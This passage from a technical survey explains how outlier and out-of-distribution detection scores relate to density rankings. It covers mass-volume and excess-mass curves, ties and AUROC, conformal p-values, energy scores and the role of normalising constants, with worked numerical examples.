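The theorem covers only non-negative scores with a finite integral. Limnios and colleagues explain that this is no real restriction, because applying a strictly increasing transform to a score doesn't change how it ranks inputs. For example, −x² doesn't meet the requirement, but exp(−x²) does, and it ranks inputs the same way.

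#### Outside the support

The condition outside the support is easy to overlook because we can't check it with in-distribution data. Suppose inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, but the in-distribution data lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The score s(x) = x is a strictly increasing transform of p on the support, because it equals p(x)/2 there. Above 1, the density is zero but the score keeps rising, so an input of 7 ranks above every training input.

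A threshold of 0.224 accepts 95% of the in-distribution data. Ranking by density would accept inputs from 0.224 to 1, but s(x) = x accepts inputs from 0.224 to 10. If outliers are uniform from 0 to 10, the density ranking accepts 7.8% of them and s(x) = x accepts 97.8%. The two detectors flag the same inputs on held-out in-distribution data.

The theorem does not determine how a score orders inputs outside the support. They all have density zero, so a score may rank a slightly blurred photograph above random noise, or the reverse, as long as both rank below the in-distribution inputs. A normal distribution has no such inputs because its support is the entire line.

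#### Flat parts

A density with a flat part can be a suboptimal score. For the measurement spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, all possible readings have the same density, so V(m) is 0.1 at every m. Scoring a reading x as 1 + x inside the interval and 0 outside it breaks these ties and lowers V(0.95) to 0.095. Any other way of breaking the ties would work equally well.

### A closer density estimate can be a worse score

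Because only the order matters, a good score can be a very poor estimate of the density. Clémençon and Thomas give an example using a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15, truncated to the interval from 0 to 1. One candidate score is this density shifted to the right by 0.05. The other is the density plus a constant of about 2.32 on the interval, and zero outside it.

The raised curve ranks inputs on the support in the same order as the true density, because adding a constant there doesn't change their order. It therefore has the optimal mass-volume curve, even though its total area is about 3.3 and it is not a density. The shifted curve ranks 0.6 above 0.45, although 0.45 is closer to the mean, and its 95% region is about 0.62 long, compared with 0.59 for the raised curve. Yet the shifted curve is closer to the true density in squared-error distance, at about 0.32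 compared with 2.32 for the raised curve.

An accurate density estimate limits the shape loss. Ohn considers an estimate that is within r of the true density at every point near the level. If the density crosses the level steadily, the loss is at most of order r², apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases. The misplaced points occupy a strip whose volume is proportional to r, and the density at each of them differs from the level by about r, so swapping them for the right points saves little volume.

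Accuracy on average gives a weaker guarantee. For an estimate with a root-mean-square error of r near the level set, Ohn proves a bound of order r^(4/3) and shows that the exponent cannot be improved without further assumptions. Halving r cuts the bound by a factor of only about 2.5. An estimate can be good nearly everywhere and still be so wrong in a few places that it puts points there on the wrong side of the level set.

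### The excess-mass curve

The mass-volume curve is awkward when the support is unbounded, because V(m) grows without limit as m approaches 1. It is also awkward to learn from, because the regions of a single score are always nested, but estimates of the smallest region made separately at several values of m may not be.

Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, propose a different criterion. They charge a price t for each unit of volume and define the excess mass of a region A as

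P(X ∈ A) − t·volume(A).

For each t, the excess-mass curve of a score records the largest value of probability mass minus t times volume that any of the score's regions reaches, so a higher curve is better. Among all possible regions, the density level set at ε = t maximizes this value, because including a point raises it when the density there exceeds t and lowers it when the density is below t.

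For the standard normal with t = 0.0584, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 has an excess mass of 0.95 − 0.0584 × 3.92, or 0.72. The best interval centred on 1 has only 0.64. Strictly increasing transforms of the density are optimal here too, so the same ranking is best under both criteria.

Goix and colleagues show that the best regions for different volume penalties, estimated from a sample, can always be made nested. Their error bounds shrink as n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, even for distributions with unbounded support. The bounds for an earlier method based on the mass-volume curve shrink as n^(−1/4).

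### Getting one level right

A detector with a fixed α needs only one level set, so its score just has to rank every input with density above ε ahead of every input with density below ε. The order within each group doesn't matter, and Ohn notes that an estimate misplaces points only where it reverses the order across the level. A score of 1 inside the level set and 0 outside it is therefore enough for that α, but it can't be used to find the level set for any other value.

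*Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* illustrates the difference with data from two overlapping round clusters. The method learns a score from pairs of points, each labelled with which point should rank higher. In one version, each pair had one point inside the region that leaves 3% outside (α = 0.03) and one point beyond it. The learned score reproduced that region's boundary reasonably well, but its other contours looked like scaled copies of the boundary and did not follow the two clusters. A different α would have required new pairs and retraining. When the pairs came from three density bands instead of two, the contours approximated the true level sets at many levels.

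The full ranking is useful when α may change later, or when people investigate flagged inputs from most to least suspicious until they run out of time. It also matters for AUROC, which depends on every threshold. If a score is tuned to one level, its AUROC mostly measures how it performs at thresholds the tuning didn't target.

### Ties

A non-decreasing transform never reverses the order of two inputs, but it can make unequal scores equal. Clipping, a common example, replaces all values beyond a limit with the limit. A constant score is also a non-decreasing transform of the density, and it gives every input the same score, so Goix and colleagues are too broad when they write at one point that any non-decreasing transform should be optimal. Their later results refer to strictly increasing transforms.

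The harm depends on where the ties are. The following figures are for the standard normal with outliers spread uniformly between −10 and 10:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) | 0.920 | 19.6% |
| p(x) with values above 0.2 lowered to 0.2 | 0.915 | 19.6% |
| p(x) with values below 0.1 raised to 0.1 | 0.884 | 100% |
| Minus the distance from 1 | 0.883 | 26.5% |

Lowering the top values gives the same score to all readings within 1.18 of the mean. These are 76% of the data, but none are near the 95% threshold, so FPR95 does not change. Raising the bottom values gives the same score to all readings more than 1.66 from the mean, which are about 9.6% of the data. The detector must now accept or reject these readings together, so to accept at least 95% of the data it must accept everything, and its FPR95 is 100%. Its AUROC still looks fairly good because ties count as half, and it is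 almost the same as the AUROC of a score centred in the wrong place.

Rounding can also create unintended ties. At forty standard deviations from the mean, the standard normal density is about 10^(−348), which is too small for the usual 64-bit number format, so the computer stores it as zero. Every reading further out also gets zero. The log-density at forty is −801, which the computer can store, and more distant readings remain in order. *When, Not How Much* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of rare events in time series, therefore limits its argument that AUROC does not change under increasing transforms to those that preserve order and exact ties in floating-point arithmetic.

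### One transform for all inputs

Inputs keep their ranking only if the same transform applies to all of them. *When, Not How Much* notes that applying a separate increasing transform to each time window preserves the ranking within each window but can change the ranking when the windows are pooled.

Sometimes a developer wants to alter the pooled ranking. Suppose a sensor takes equal numbers of readings by day and by night. Both sets are normally distributed around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 1 by day and 2 by night. A single density level that rejects 5% of all readings rejects about 3% of the day readings and 7% of the night readings. Ohn describes a score that instead replaces each reading's density with the share of readings under the same conditions that have a lower density. A threshold of 0.05 then rejects 5% of the readings in each period. But the accepted region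 is no longer the smallest that holds 95% of all readings, because the new score reorders day readings relative to night readings.

### Thresholds and AUROC

AUROC and thresholds set on held-out data, two of the tools researchers use most with outlier scores, depend only on how the scores rank inputs. A strictly increasing transform of the score leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves every comparison between an in-distribution input and an OOD input, including ties.

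This makes AUROC a fair way to compare scores on very different scales, but it also limits what AUROC can show. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) points out that a purely rank-based measure assesses potential predictive ability, and that judging a method's actual value in an application requires other tools. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still flag every input if its threshold is wrong.

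The usual remedy is to take the threshold from held-out in-distribution data. With 1,000 held-out scores in ascending order and no ties, setting γ to the 51st makes the detector flag the 50 below it, or 5%. Taking the logarithm of every score first replaces γ with log γ and doesn't change the decisions. The small exception is when software places the threshold partway between two neighbouring scores. The midpoint of their logarithms, for example, is not the logarithm of their midpoint, so an input that scores between them may pass under one version and fail under the other.

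Counting held-out inputs is safer than relying on the probabilities that a fitted density assigns to its own regions. In Ohn's example, a single normal density ranked inputs from a two-humped distribution, and the region to which it assigned 90% of the probability actually held 98%. Held-out data can correct the threshold, but the region remains a single interval that includes the sparse stretch between the humps.

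### Conformal p-values

A p-value is a more informative output than a yes-or-no flag, and it too can come from ranks alone. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a construction that works with almost any outlier score. One fits the score on one part of the in-distribution data, computes it on n further inputs, called the calibration set, and then gives a new input x the value

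u(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with s(Xᵢ) ≤ s(x))/(n + 1).

Suppose 3 of 199 calibration scores are at or below the new input's score. The input's p-value is then (1 + 3)/200 = 0.02, so a detector with α = 0.05 flags it.

If the new input is in-distribution and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. A p-value of 0.05 or less requires one of the ten lowest places, which has probability 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only raise a p-value, since the formula counts equal scores, so they can only make the test flag fewer inputs. For example, if the density is clipped from below at 0.1, even an extreme reading ties with about a tenth of the calibration set, so its p-value is about 0.1 and a 5% test will rarely flag it.

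The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself and keeps the p-value from being zero. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.005 when n is 199. A detector that should raise a false alarm only once in a thousand inputs therefore needs at least 999 calibration inputs to flag anything.

#### Exchangeability

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the calibration inputs and the new input does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but calibration data from winter and test data from summer may not. The detector's false alarm rate can then far exceed α, even though every summer input is legitimate for the task.

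The score must also treat calibration and test inputs alike, which is why *ConfHit* (2026) and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) require it to be trained independently of the calibration data. For example, the score might be minus the distance to the nearest training point. If the training points also serve as the calibration set, each is at distance zero from itself and gets the highest possible score. Any new input that does not exactly match a training point then scores below all of them and gets the smallest possible p-value, however ordinary it is.

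#### How firm the false-alarm rate is

The 5% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. Once a developer has collected one set, the detector's false-alarm rate is fixed, and it may be above or below 5%. For scores without ties, Bates and colleagues cite a result that this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. One team could easily get a rate of 3.5% and another 6.5%. The relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), so a small α needs a large calibration set. Even with 1,600 inputs, a detector with a nominal rate of 1% may have an actual rate above 1.5%.

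Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid, with a chosen confidence, for the particular calibration set in use. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector misses more outliers.

P-values that share a calibration set are also dependent, because an unusually high set of calibration scores lowers them all. This matters when someone combines them to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent p-values, has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, still works on average.

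#### Detection still depends on the score

The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on p(x) and holds for any fixed score, including a random number drawn afresh for each input. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that random score flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and 5% of outliers. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* likewise states that how well the score discriminates does not affect the validity of the p-values but directly affects how many outliers the detector finds. At the same false-alarm rate, with outliers uniform between −10 and 10, the density ranking catches 80.4% of them and −|x − 1| catches 73.5%.

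The order also determines what a p-value means. According to *A Rank-SVM Approach to Anomaly Detection* (2014), if a score preserves the density ranking, the rank it gives an input converges to the share of in-distribution data with a density no higher than that input's. A p-value of 0.02 then means the input is at the edge of the level set that holds 98% of the data, which for the standard normal is about 2.33 from the mean on either side. If the score is −|x − 1| instead and the calibration set is large, an input of 2.33 gets a p-value of about 0.38 and an input of −2.33 gets about 0.01, although the two have the same density. Both p-values are valid, but neither indicates how low the density is.

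Which ranking detects the most outliers depends on how the outliers are distributed. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) studies how to locate the point where a sequence switches from one distribution to another. The most powerful score for that problem is the likelihood ratio of the two distributions, and the paper constructs an estimate of it whose power approaches the optimum as the sample grows. In outlier detection, the corresponding ratio can rank inputs differently from the density when the outliers are not uniform. Suppose a faulty sensor always returns values between −1.9 and −1.7. If both thresholds are set to accept 95% of ordinary readings, the density ranking accepts all the faulty readings, while the score −|x − 1| flags all of them.

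## What changes when a score need not integrate to one or stay non-negative?

A density integrates to one and is never negative, but an outlier score, as Hofmann and colleagues note, needs neither property. Dropping both makes scores much easier to build, since nearly any function a network can compute becomes a candidate, but it also loses some less obvious benefits. Normalisation puts densities from different classes or models on a common scale, and during training it stops a model from scoring everything highly. Non-negativity lets us take logarithms and read the integral over a region as a probability.

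### A constant that drops out

Any density that is positive everywhere has the form

p(x) = exp(g(x))/Z, with Z = ∫ exp(g(x)) dx,

where g is some function and Z is the normalising constant. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = g(x) − log Z. Since Z is the same number for every input, g differs from the log-density by the same amount everywhere and ranks inputs identically. For the standard normal, g(x) = −x²/2 and Z = √(2π), or about 2.507, so g is 0.919 above the log-density at every x.

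Models of this form are called energy-based models, and −g(x) is the energy. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, points out that a detector can threshold the energy directly without computing Z. This saves a lot of computation, because Z for a 32-by-32 colour image is an integral over 3,072 dimensions, and a grid with only two values per dimension would have about 10^925 points. Any network with a single output can also serve as g, whereas a normalising flow, which computes an exact density, has to consist of invertible transformations. Despite this freedom, plain energy-based models were no better than other density models at detecting OOD inputs on most of the datasets Elflein tried.

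### Scores with no density behind them

Dropping Z is harmless only if Z is finite. More generally, which scores rank inputs as some density does?

Suppose a score s ranks inputs exactly as a density p does, and let t be any value the score takes above its minimum. Inputs that score t have some positive density δ, and inputs that score higher have more. The total probability is 1, so the region where s(x) ≥ t must have finite volume, at most 1/δ. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* uses the same inequality for its own scores.

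The condition is also sufficient, provided that at least one of these regions has positive volume. To build the density, choose a decreasing sequence of score levels such that every score above the minimum reaches at least one of them. Let Vₖ be the volume of the region at or above the k-th level, and place a layer of height 2^(−k)/(1 + Vₖ) over that region. Together the layers integrate to at most 1, and their sum never decreases as the score rises. Multiplying this sum by a positive, bounded, strictly increasing function of s also distinguishes inputs whose scores differ but lie between the same two levels. Dividing the result by its integral gives a density with the same ranking as s.

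A score s can rank inputs as a density does even when exp(s) cannot be normalized. For example, s(x) = −log(1 + |x|) gives exp(s) = 1/(1 + |x|), which has infinite area. But the region above any level of s is a finite interval, and exp(2s) = 1/(1 + |x|)² has an area of 2, so exp(2s)/2 is a density with the same ranking. No density ranks inputs as s(x) = x does, because every region x ≥ t is infinitely long.

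On a bounded input space, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, every region has finite volume, so only a constant score needs separate treatment, and it corresponds to the uniform density. The finite-volume condition matters for sensor readings with no fixed range, or for images that reach the network without the usual rescaling. Meeting it means only that the score ranks inputs by some density, which may be nothing like that of the in-distribution data.

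### The energy score

The best-known unnormalised score comes from ordinary classifiers. A classifier with K classes computes K numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), called logits, and the softmax function turns them into class probabilities by dividing each exp(fₖ(x)) by their sum. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the logarithm of that sum as an outlier score:

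s(x) = log Σ exp(fₖ(x)).

They call −s(x) the energy and include a temperature parameter, set to 1 here. In one example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a foreign picture of a house number. The two images' energy scores were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. Over six foreign image collections, the average FPR95 was 33.0% with the energy score and 51.0% with the highest class probability. The energy score raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it lowered the AUROC on two of the six collections.

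Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is theoretically aligned with the density, because it equals log p(x) plus a constant if exp(fₖ(x)) is proportional to the joint density of inputs and classes. Ordinary training does not enforce that condition, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Adding the same number c(x) to every logit at x multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c(x)), which cancels. The class probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the energy score s(x) becomes s(x) + c(x). *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) uses this argument to show that the score need not follow the density. Since c can be any function, the same class probabilities are compatible with any ranking of inputs by energy score.

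Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example with normally distributed classes. Take two equally common classes with means 2 and −2 and variance 1. One set of logits that gives the correct class probabilities is −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2. Subtracting the common term −x²/2 leaves 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, which a single-layer network can represent. The probabilities agree everywhere, but the energy scores do not:

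| x | Density | Probability of the class at 2 | Energy score, squared-distance logits | Energy score, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.5 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10^(−15) | 1.0000 | −32.00 | 18.00 |

Both classifiers are as accurate as possible, but only the one with squared-distance logits has a score equal to the log-density plus a constant. With linear logits, a reading of 10 ranks far above a reading of 2, and the score grows without limit in both directions, so no density ranks inputs the same way.

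Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of in-distribution data overall, and a calculation partly supports this. If the logits at one training input could move freely, a small gradient step would raise the correct logit and lower the others by the same total amount. With two classes and a probability q for the correct one, the energy score changes in proportion to (2q − 1)(1 − q). That product is 0.08 at q = 0.9, −0.28 at q = 0.3 and nearly zero at q = 0.999. Training therefore tends to raise the score of inputs that the network already classifies correctly, but has little effect once the network is confident. This may explain part of the score's success on benchmarks, but the loss has no term for inputs away from the training data.

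One remedy is to add such a term. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network on outliers from a large collection of web images, penalising in-distribution inputs whose scores fell below one margin and outliers whose scores rose above a lower one. The average FPR95 dropped to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible solution to this training problem keeps the optimal class probabilities and optimises the energy independently, which the freedom in c(x) makes possible. But the resulting score depends on the training outliers as well as on p(x). Suppose the margins are 25 and 5, and let r(x) be the density of the training outliers. The expected loss is then smallest at

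s(x) = (25·p(x) + 5·r(x))/(p(x) + r(x)).

The score depends only on the ratio p(x)/r(x) of the in-distribution density to the outlier density. Where this ratio is three, for example, the score is 20. The score therefore ranks inputs in the same order as p(x) if the training outliers are uniform, but not in general.

*Density-driven Regularization for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) instead uses a penalty that sums the exponentiated logits over the training data and compares each class's share of the total with the class's actual frequency. Its supplement proves that adding one constant to all logits at every input leaves the penalty unchanged, but such a shift doesn't affect how inputs are ranked. Adding an input-dependent c(x) generally does change the penalty. However, with ten classes the comparison imposes only nine independent conditions on c(x), which can take a different value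 at every input.

### Far from the training data

Many classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In 2019, Hein and colleagues proved that such networks typically become fully confident far from their training data. As Elflein explains, a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each one. A ray going outwards eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there each logit changes at a constant rate. If two logits grow by 3 and 1 per unit of distance, they are about 15 and 5 after five units, and the leading class has a probability of 99.995%.

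Confidence depends on the difference between the slopes, but the energy score depends on the largest slope. If the slopes are −1 and −3, the classifier becomes just as confident while the energy score falls. If the largest slope is positive, the score grows without bound, as it did with the linear logits above.

A score could grow without limit along a ray and still exceed a given level t only inside a tube that thins quickly enough to have finite volume. A ReLU network cannot produce such a score, because its output changes by at most some fixed amount L per unit of distance. If the score is 100L above t at some point, it is above t throughout a ball of radius 100 around that point. The radius of this ball grows without limit further along the ray, so the region above t has infinite volume.

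Elflein observed the problem in a ReLU classifier trained on three round clusters of points in a plane. The classifier separated the clusters perfectly, but its energy score increased with distance from all of them. Training on outliers did not necessarily help. Elflein trained a version of Liu and colleagues' method on small pictures of clothing, with uniform noise as the outliers, and tested it on out-of-distribution images whose pixel values were left between 0 and 255 instead of rescaled to between 0 and 1. The area under its precision-recall curve, another measure that is 100% for perfect separation, was 30.7%. Elflein's own model, whose training includes a density term, reached 100%. The outlier-trained network's scores kept growing over the tested range. Assuming the growth continues, Elflein infers that the network's normalising constant is infinite.

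Elflein also adapts a design by Meinke and colleagues that provably makes the score fall. The last hidden layer ends in ReLUs, so its outputs are never negative, and all the weights after it are negative. As the hidden outputs grow along a ray, every logit falls towards minus infinity. The proof holds only if the hidden outputs keep changing along the ray. If they level off in some direction, so does the score, and the region where the score exceeds a threshold can still have infinite volume. For example, the score −|x₂| in a plane falls in almost every direction, but the region where it exceeds −1 is an infinitely long strip.

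### Constants that differ between classes

A detector can drop a constant from the density only if that constant is the same for all inputs. Suppose half the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half from one with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1. A common score is minus half the squared distance from the nearest class mean, measured in that class's standard deviations. Readings of 2 and 10.2 are both two standard deviations from their class means, so both score −2. But the class densities at those points are 0.054 and 0.54, because the second class has the same total probability spread over a tenth of the length. The score leaves out the normalizing constants, which are √(2π) for the first class and 0.1·√(2π) for the second.

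The distance score also puts some pairs in the wrong order. A reading of 10.29 scores lower than a reading of 2, although its density is about 10% higher. To hold 95% of the data, the region defined by the distance score must include everything within 1.96 standard deviations of each mean, a total length of 4.31. The density level set holds the same share in a total length of 3.90, extending 1.68 standard deviations on either side of the first mean and 2.72 on either side of the second. In higher dimensions, even small differences in spread are enough to cause such errors. If one class is 10% wider than another in each of 100 dimensions, their normalizing constants differ by a factor of about 14,000.

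If normal classes have the same covariance matrix, their densities are divided by the same normalizing constant, β. Morteza and Li prove that for k equally common classes of this kind, thresholding the score log Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/2), where dᵢ is the Mahalanobis distance from class i, gives the same decisions as thresholding the true density. A density threshold of ε becomes a score threshold of log(kβε). They also give a version that weights classes by frequency, which corrects for unequal class sizes but still assumes equal covariances.

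In *CONJNORM*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) try to estimate the normalizing constants. They write the density of the encoder's feature vectors z for class k as qₖ(z)/Φₖ, where Φₖ is the integral of qₖ. They argue that the energy score, which leaves out Φₖ, follows the density only when all the Φₖ are equal. They define qₖ(z) as exp(−d(z, μₖ)), where μₖ is the class mean and d is a distance-like function whose shape depends on a tunable exponent. At one setting of the exponent, d is half the squared Euclidean distance.

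To estimate Φₖ, the method uses importance sampling, averaging qₖ(z) divided by the sampling density over a sample of training features. This estimate is unbiased if the points come from the density in the denominator. Peng and colleagues treat that density as uniform, but training features are concentrated where the in-distribution density is high. The procedure therefore estimates the average of qₖ over the in-distribution data, up to a common factor, instead of its integral over space. With squared Euclidean distance, the true Φₖ is the same for every class. But for two well-separated, equally common classes in one dimension with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, the averages are 0.354 and 0.498 respectively. Dividing by them lowers the score of the tighter class relative to the other, although its true density has the higher peak.

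The theorem behind CONJNORM gives the class density as exp(−d(z, μₖ)) times a factor that depends on z but not on the class. Peng and colleagues also drop this factor, treating it as a constant, which is correct for squared Euclidean distance but not in general. For an exponential distribution with mean μ, the matching d is x/μ − log(x/μ) − 1, and the factor is proportional to 1/x. The density is highest near zero and falls steadily, but exp(−d) alone is highest at x = μ, so dropping the factor changes how inputs are ranked.

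The method still did well on benchmarks. When the in-distribution data was CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the method's average FPR95 was 28.3%, compared with 41.4% for the best of the other methods listed and 68.5% for the energy score. But Peng and colleagues also tuned the shape of d, so the estimated constants may not have caused the improvement.

### Normalisation as a pressure in training

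Z cannot be left out during training. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a density, maximises the average of g(x) − log Z over the training data. Without log Z, the model could increase this average without limit by adding ever larger constants to g. With log Z included, raising g in one place increases Z and so lowers the density everywhere else. Each gradient step raises g at the training data and lowers it at points drawn from the model's current distribution. If the model gives high density to a region with no data, many of these points fall there, and training lowers g in that region.

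Drawing those samples is difficult. Elflein describes a common method, Langevin dynamics, which starts from some point and repeatedly moves it a little towards higher g while adding random noise. With a limited number of steps, the samples are only approximate. Score matching instead fits the slope of log p(x) with respect to x, which removes log Z. However, slopes do not determine the relative heights of separate clusters. Raising g by a constant over one isolated cluster changes no slope at any data point, so the change can go unnoticed even though it alters the ranking between clusters.

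The density term, log p(x), also removes the ambiguity in the energy score. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train a classifier to maximise log p(x) + log p(y | x), where y is the class and p(x) comes from the normalised energy. Adding the same c(x) to every logit leaves log p(y | x) unchanged but generally changes log p(x).

#### Collapse

When a score need not integrate to one, training can make it useless unless something else stops it from being high everywhere. In 2018, Lukas Ruff and others introduced Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains an encoder to map in-distribution inputs close to a fixed centre and uses minus the squared distance from the centre as the score. An encoder that maps every input to the centre has zero loss, but its score is constant and its AUROC is 0.5. The original design rules out this solution by restricting the network,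 for example by removing the bias terms that would let it output the centre for every input.

AP-OOD, the text detector by Hofmann and colleagues, uses a penalty instead. It projects a pooled representation of the text onto several learned directions, called heads, and measures the squared distance from a reference value along each. In one dimension with plain averaging, the loss is

w²v − log w²,

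where w is the learned weight and v is the variance of the training representations. The first term alone would be smallest at w = 0, which makes all distances zero. The second grows without limit as w approaches zero. Setting the derivative with respect to w² to zero gives v − 1/w² = 0, so w² = 1/v. If v = 0.25, the best w² is 4, with a loss of −0.39, compared with 0.25 at w² = 1 and 1.23 at w² = 16.

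At this solution, the score is −(z − μ)²/v − log v, where μ is the training mean. This equals 2 log p(z) + log 2π for a normal density with variance v, so the log v term serves the same purpose as log Z. After training, this term is the same for every input and no longer affects the ranking.

With several heads, the match is less complete because the penalty applies to each head separately. Suppose the representations vary independently in two directions, with variances 1 and 0.01. With plain averaging, one optimal head in each direction gives a total loss of −2.61, but two heads in the low-variance direction give −7.21. The second solution ignores the high-variance direction, so its regions are infinitely long strips. A normalised normal density would instead use the logarithm of a determinant, which tends to minus infinity as the heads line up and so rules this solution out. AP-OOD normally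 uses attention pooling, which gives some words more weight than others. Hofmann and colleagues show a toy example where the loss with attention pooling has two basins. Heads with different starting points can then settle in different places, but the loss does not force them to.

Outliers in the training set can also prevent collapse. When they are available, AP-OOD adds a penalty proportional to −log(1 − exp(−d²)) for each outlier at distance d. The penalty is 0.05 at d² = 3, 4.6 at d² = 0.01 and infinite at zero, so mapping every input to the same place no longer minimises the loss.

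#### Normalised autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it, and many detectors use the negative of the reconstruction error as the score. Standard training lowers the error on in-distribution data but does not raise it anywhere else. If the data lie near a line in a plane, an autoencoder that keeps only the position along the line reconstructs every point on that line perfectly, including points a million units from the data.

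Sangwoong Yoon, Yung-Kyun Noh and Frank Park introduced the normalised autoencoder in 2021. It treats its reconstruction error as an energy and is trained by maximum likelihood. Training searches for points that the autoencoder reconstructs well, starting in its compressed space, and raises their error if they lie away from the data. In 2022, Barry Dillon and colleagues applied the idea to jets of particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Ordinary autoencoders can miss anomalies that are simpler than the training data, because simple inputs are easy to reconstruct. The normalised version identified anomalous jets whether they were more or less complex than the training jets.

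### Negative values

Many scores, such as negated distances, are negative. This usually doesn't matter, because exponentiating them makes them positive without changing the ranking.

A different case arises when an estimate of the density itself dips below zero. With an ordinary non-negative bump, the blurring error of a kernel density estimate shrinks no faster than about h², where h is the bandwidth, however smooth the density. A higher-order kernel can do better by cancelling the leading part of the error, but to do so the bump must be negative somewhere. One example is

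K(u) = ½(3 − u²)·φ(u),

where φ is the standard normal density and u is the distance from the sample point in bandwidths. It integrates to one and is negative when |u| exceeds √3, or about 1.73.

Around an isolated sample point, this kernel gives a strange ranking:

| Distance in bandwidths | K(u) | exp(K(u)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.598 | 1.819 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1.274 |
| 2 | −0.027 | 0.973 |
| 3 | −0.013 | 0.987 |
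| 5 | −0.00002 | 1.000 |

The kernel's lowest value, −0.033, is at 2.24 bandwidths. Beyond that the kernel rises towards zero, so a reading five bandwidths away ranks above one two bandwidths away. With a threshold of −0.01, a detector would flag readings between about two and three bandwidths from the point and accept everything further out. The accepted region has infinite volume, so no density has this ranking. Exponentiating the kernel makes every value positive but keeps the same ranking, and the integral is infinite because the values approach 1 at large distances. Replacing negative values with zero works better, because dividing the result by its area gives a proper density. All readings beyond 1.73 bandwidths then tie for the lowest rank.

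Negative values also cause problems beyond the ranking. The kernel assigns a probability of 1.07 to the region within 1.73 bandwidths and −0.07 to everything outside it. Negative values have no real logarithm, so an average log-likelihood that includes them is undefined. Reciprocals can reverse the intended order. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, average a non-negative kernel over training features and flag an input when the reciprocal of that average is too high. They note that the average only has to reflect closeness to the training data, not match the true density. But their rule does require the average to be positive. An input with an estimate of 0.001 has a reciprocal of 1,000 and is flagged as an outlier, but one with an estimate of −0.027 has a reciprocal of about −37 and would rank as more ordinary than any input with a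 positive estimate.

A positive but unnormalised function avoids most of these problems. Its logarithm exists, and the ratio of two such functions ranks inputs in the same order as the true density ratio, because the normalising constants multiply every ratio by the same factor. But without those constants, we don't know which ratio corresponds to equal densities. If the constants are 100 and 1, for example, equal densities give a ratio of 100. The probability of a region is also unknown without the normalising constant Z, although a detector can still set its threshold from the ranks of held-out data.

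### Comparing and combining scores from different models

Two energy-based models generally have different normalizing constants Z, so g₁(x) > g₂(x) does not mean that the first model assigns x the higher density. Comparing their average values of g on held-out data also isn't enough to tell which model fits better, because adding 5 to g₁ raises both its average and its log Z by 5, leaving the density unchanged.

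When a detector combines the models, the missing normalizing constants can affect how it ranks inputs, depending on the method of combination. Adding log-scores preserves the ranking, because g₁(x) + g₂(x) differs from log p₁(x) + log p₂(x) by the same amount for every input. Averaging the densities, or taking the larger or smaller one, can change it. Suppose input A has densities 0.4 and 0.01 under the two models, and input B has 0.1 under both. The average ranks A first, with 0.205 against 0.1. If the second model leaves out a constant of 10, its values become 0.1 for A and 1 for B, and the average ranks B first, with 0.55 against 0.25. The product, which is equivalent to adding log-scores, ranks B first in both cases.

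Adding densities without normalising them changes their weights in the mixture. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the functions exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − 10)²/0.02) have areas of 2.507 and 0.251. Their sum is therefore proportional to a mixture that gives the first class a weight of 10/11, even though the classes are equally common. The energy score adds the exponentials of the logits in the same way, so any mismatch between class constants implicitly reweights the classes, as if their frequencies had changed.

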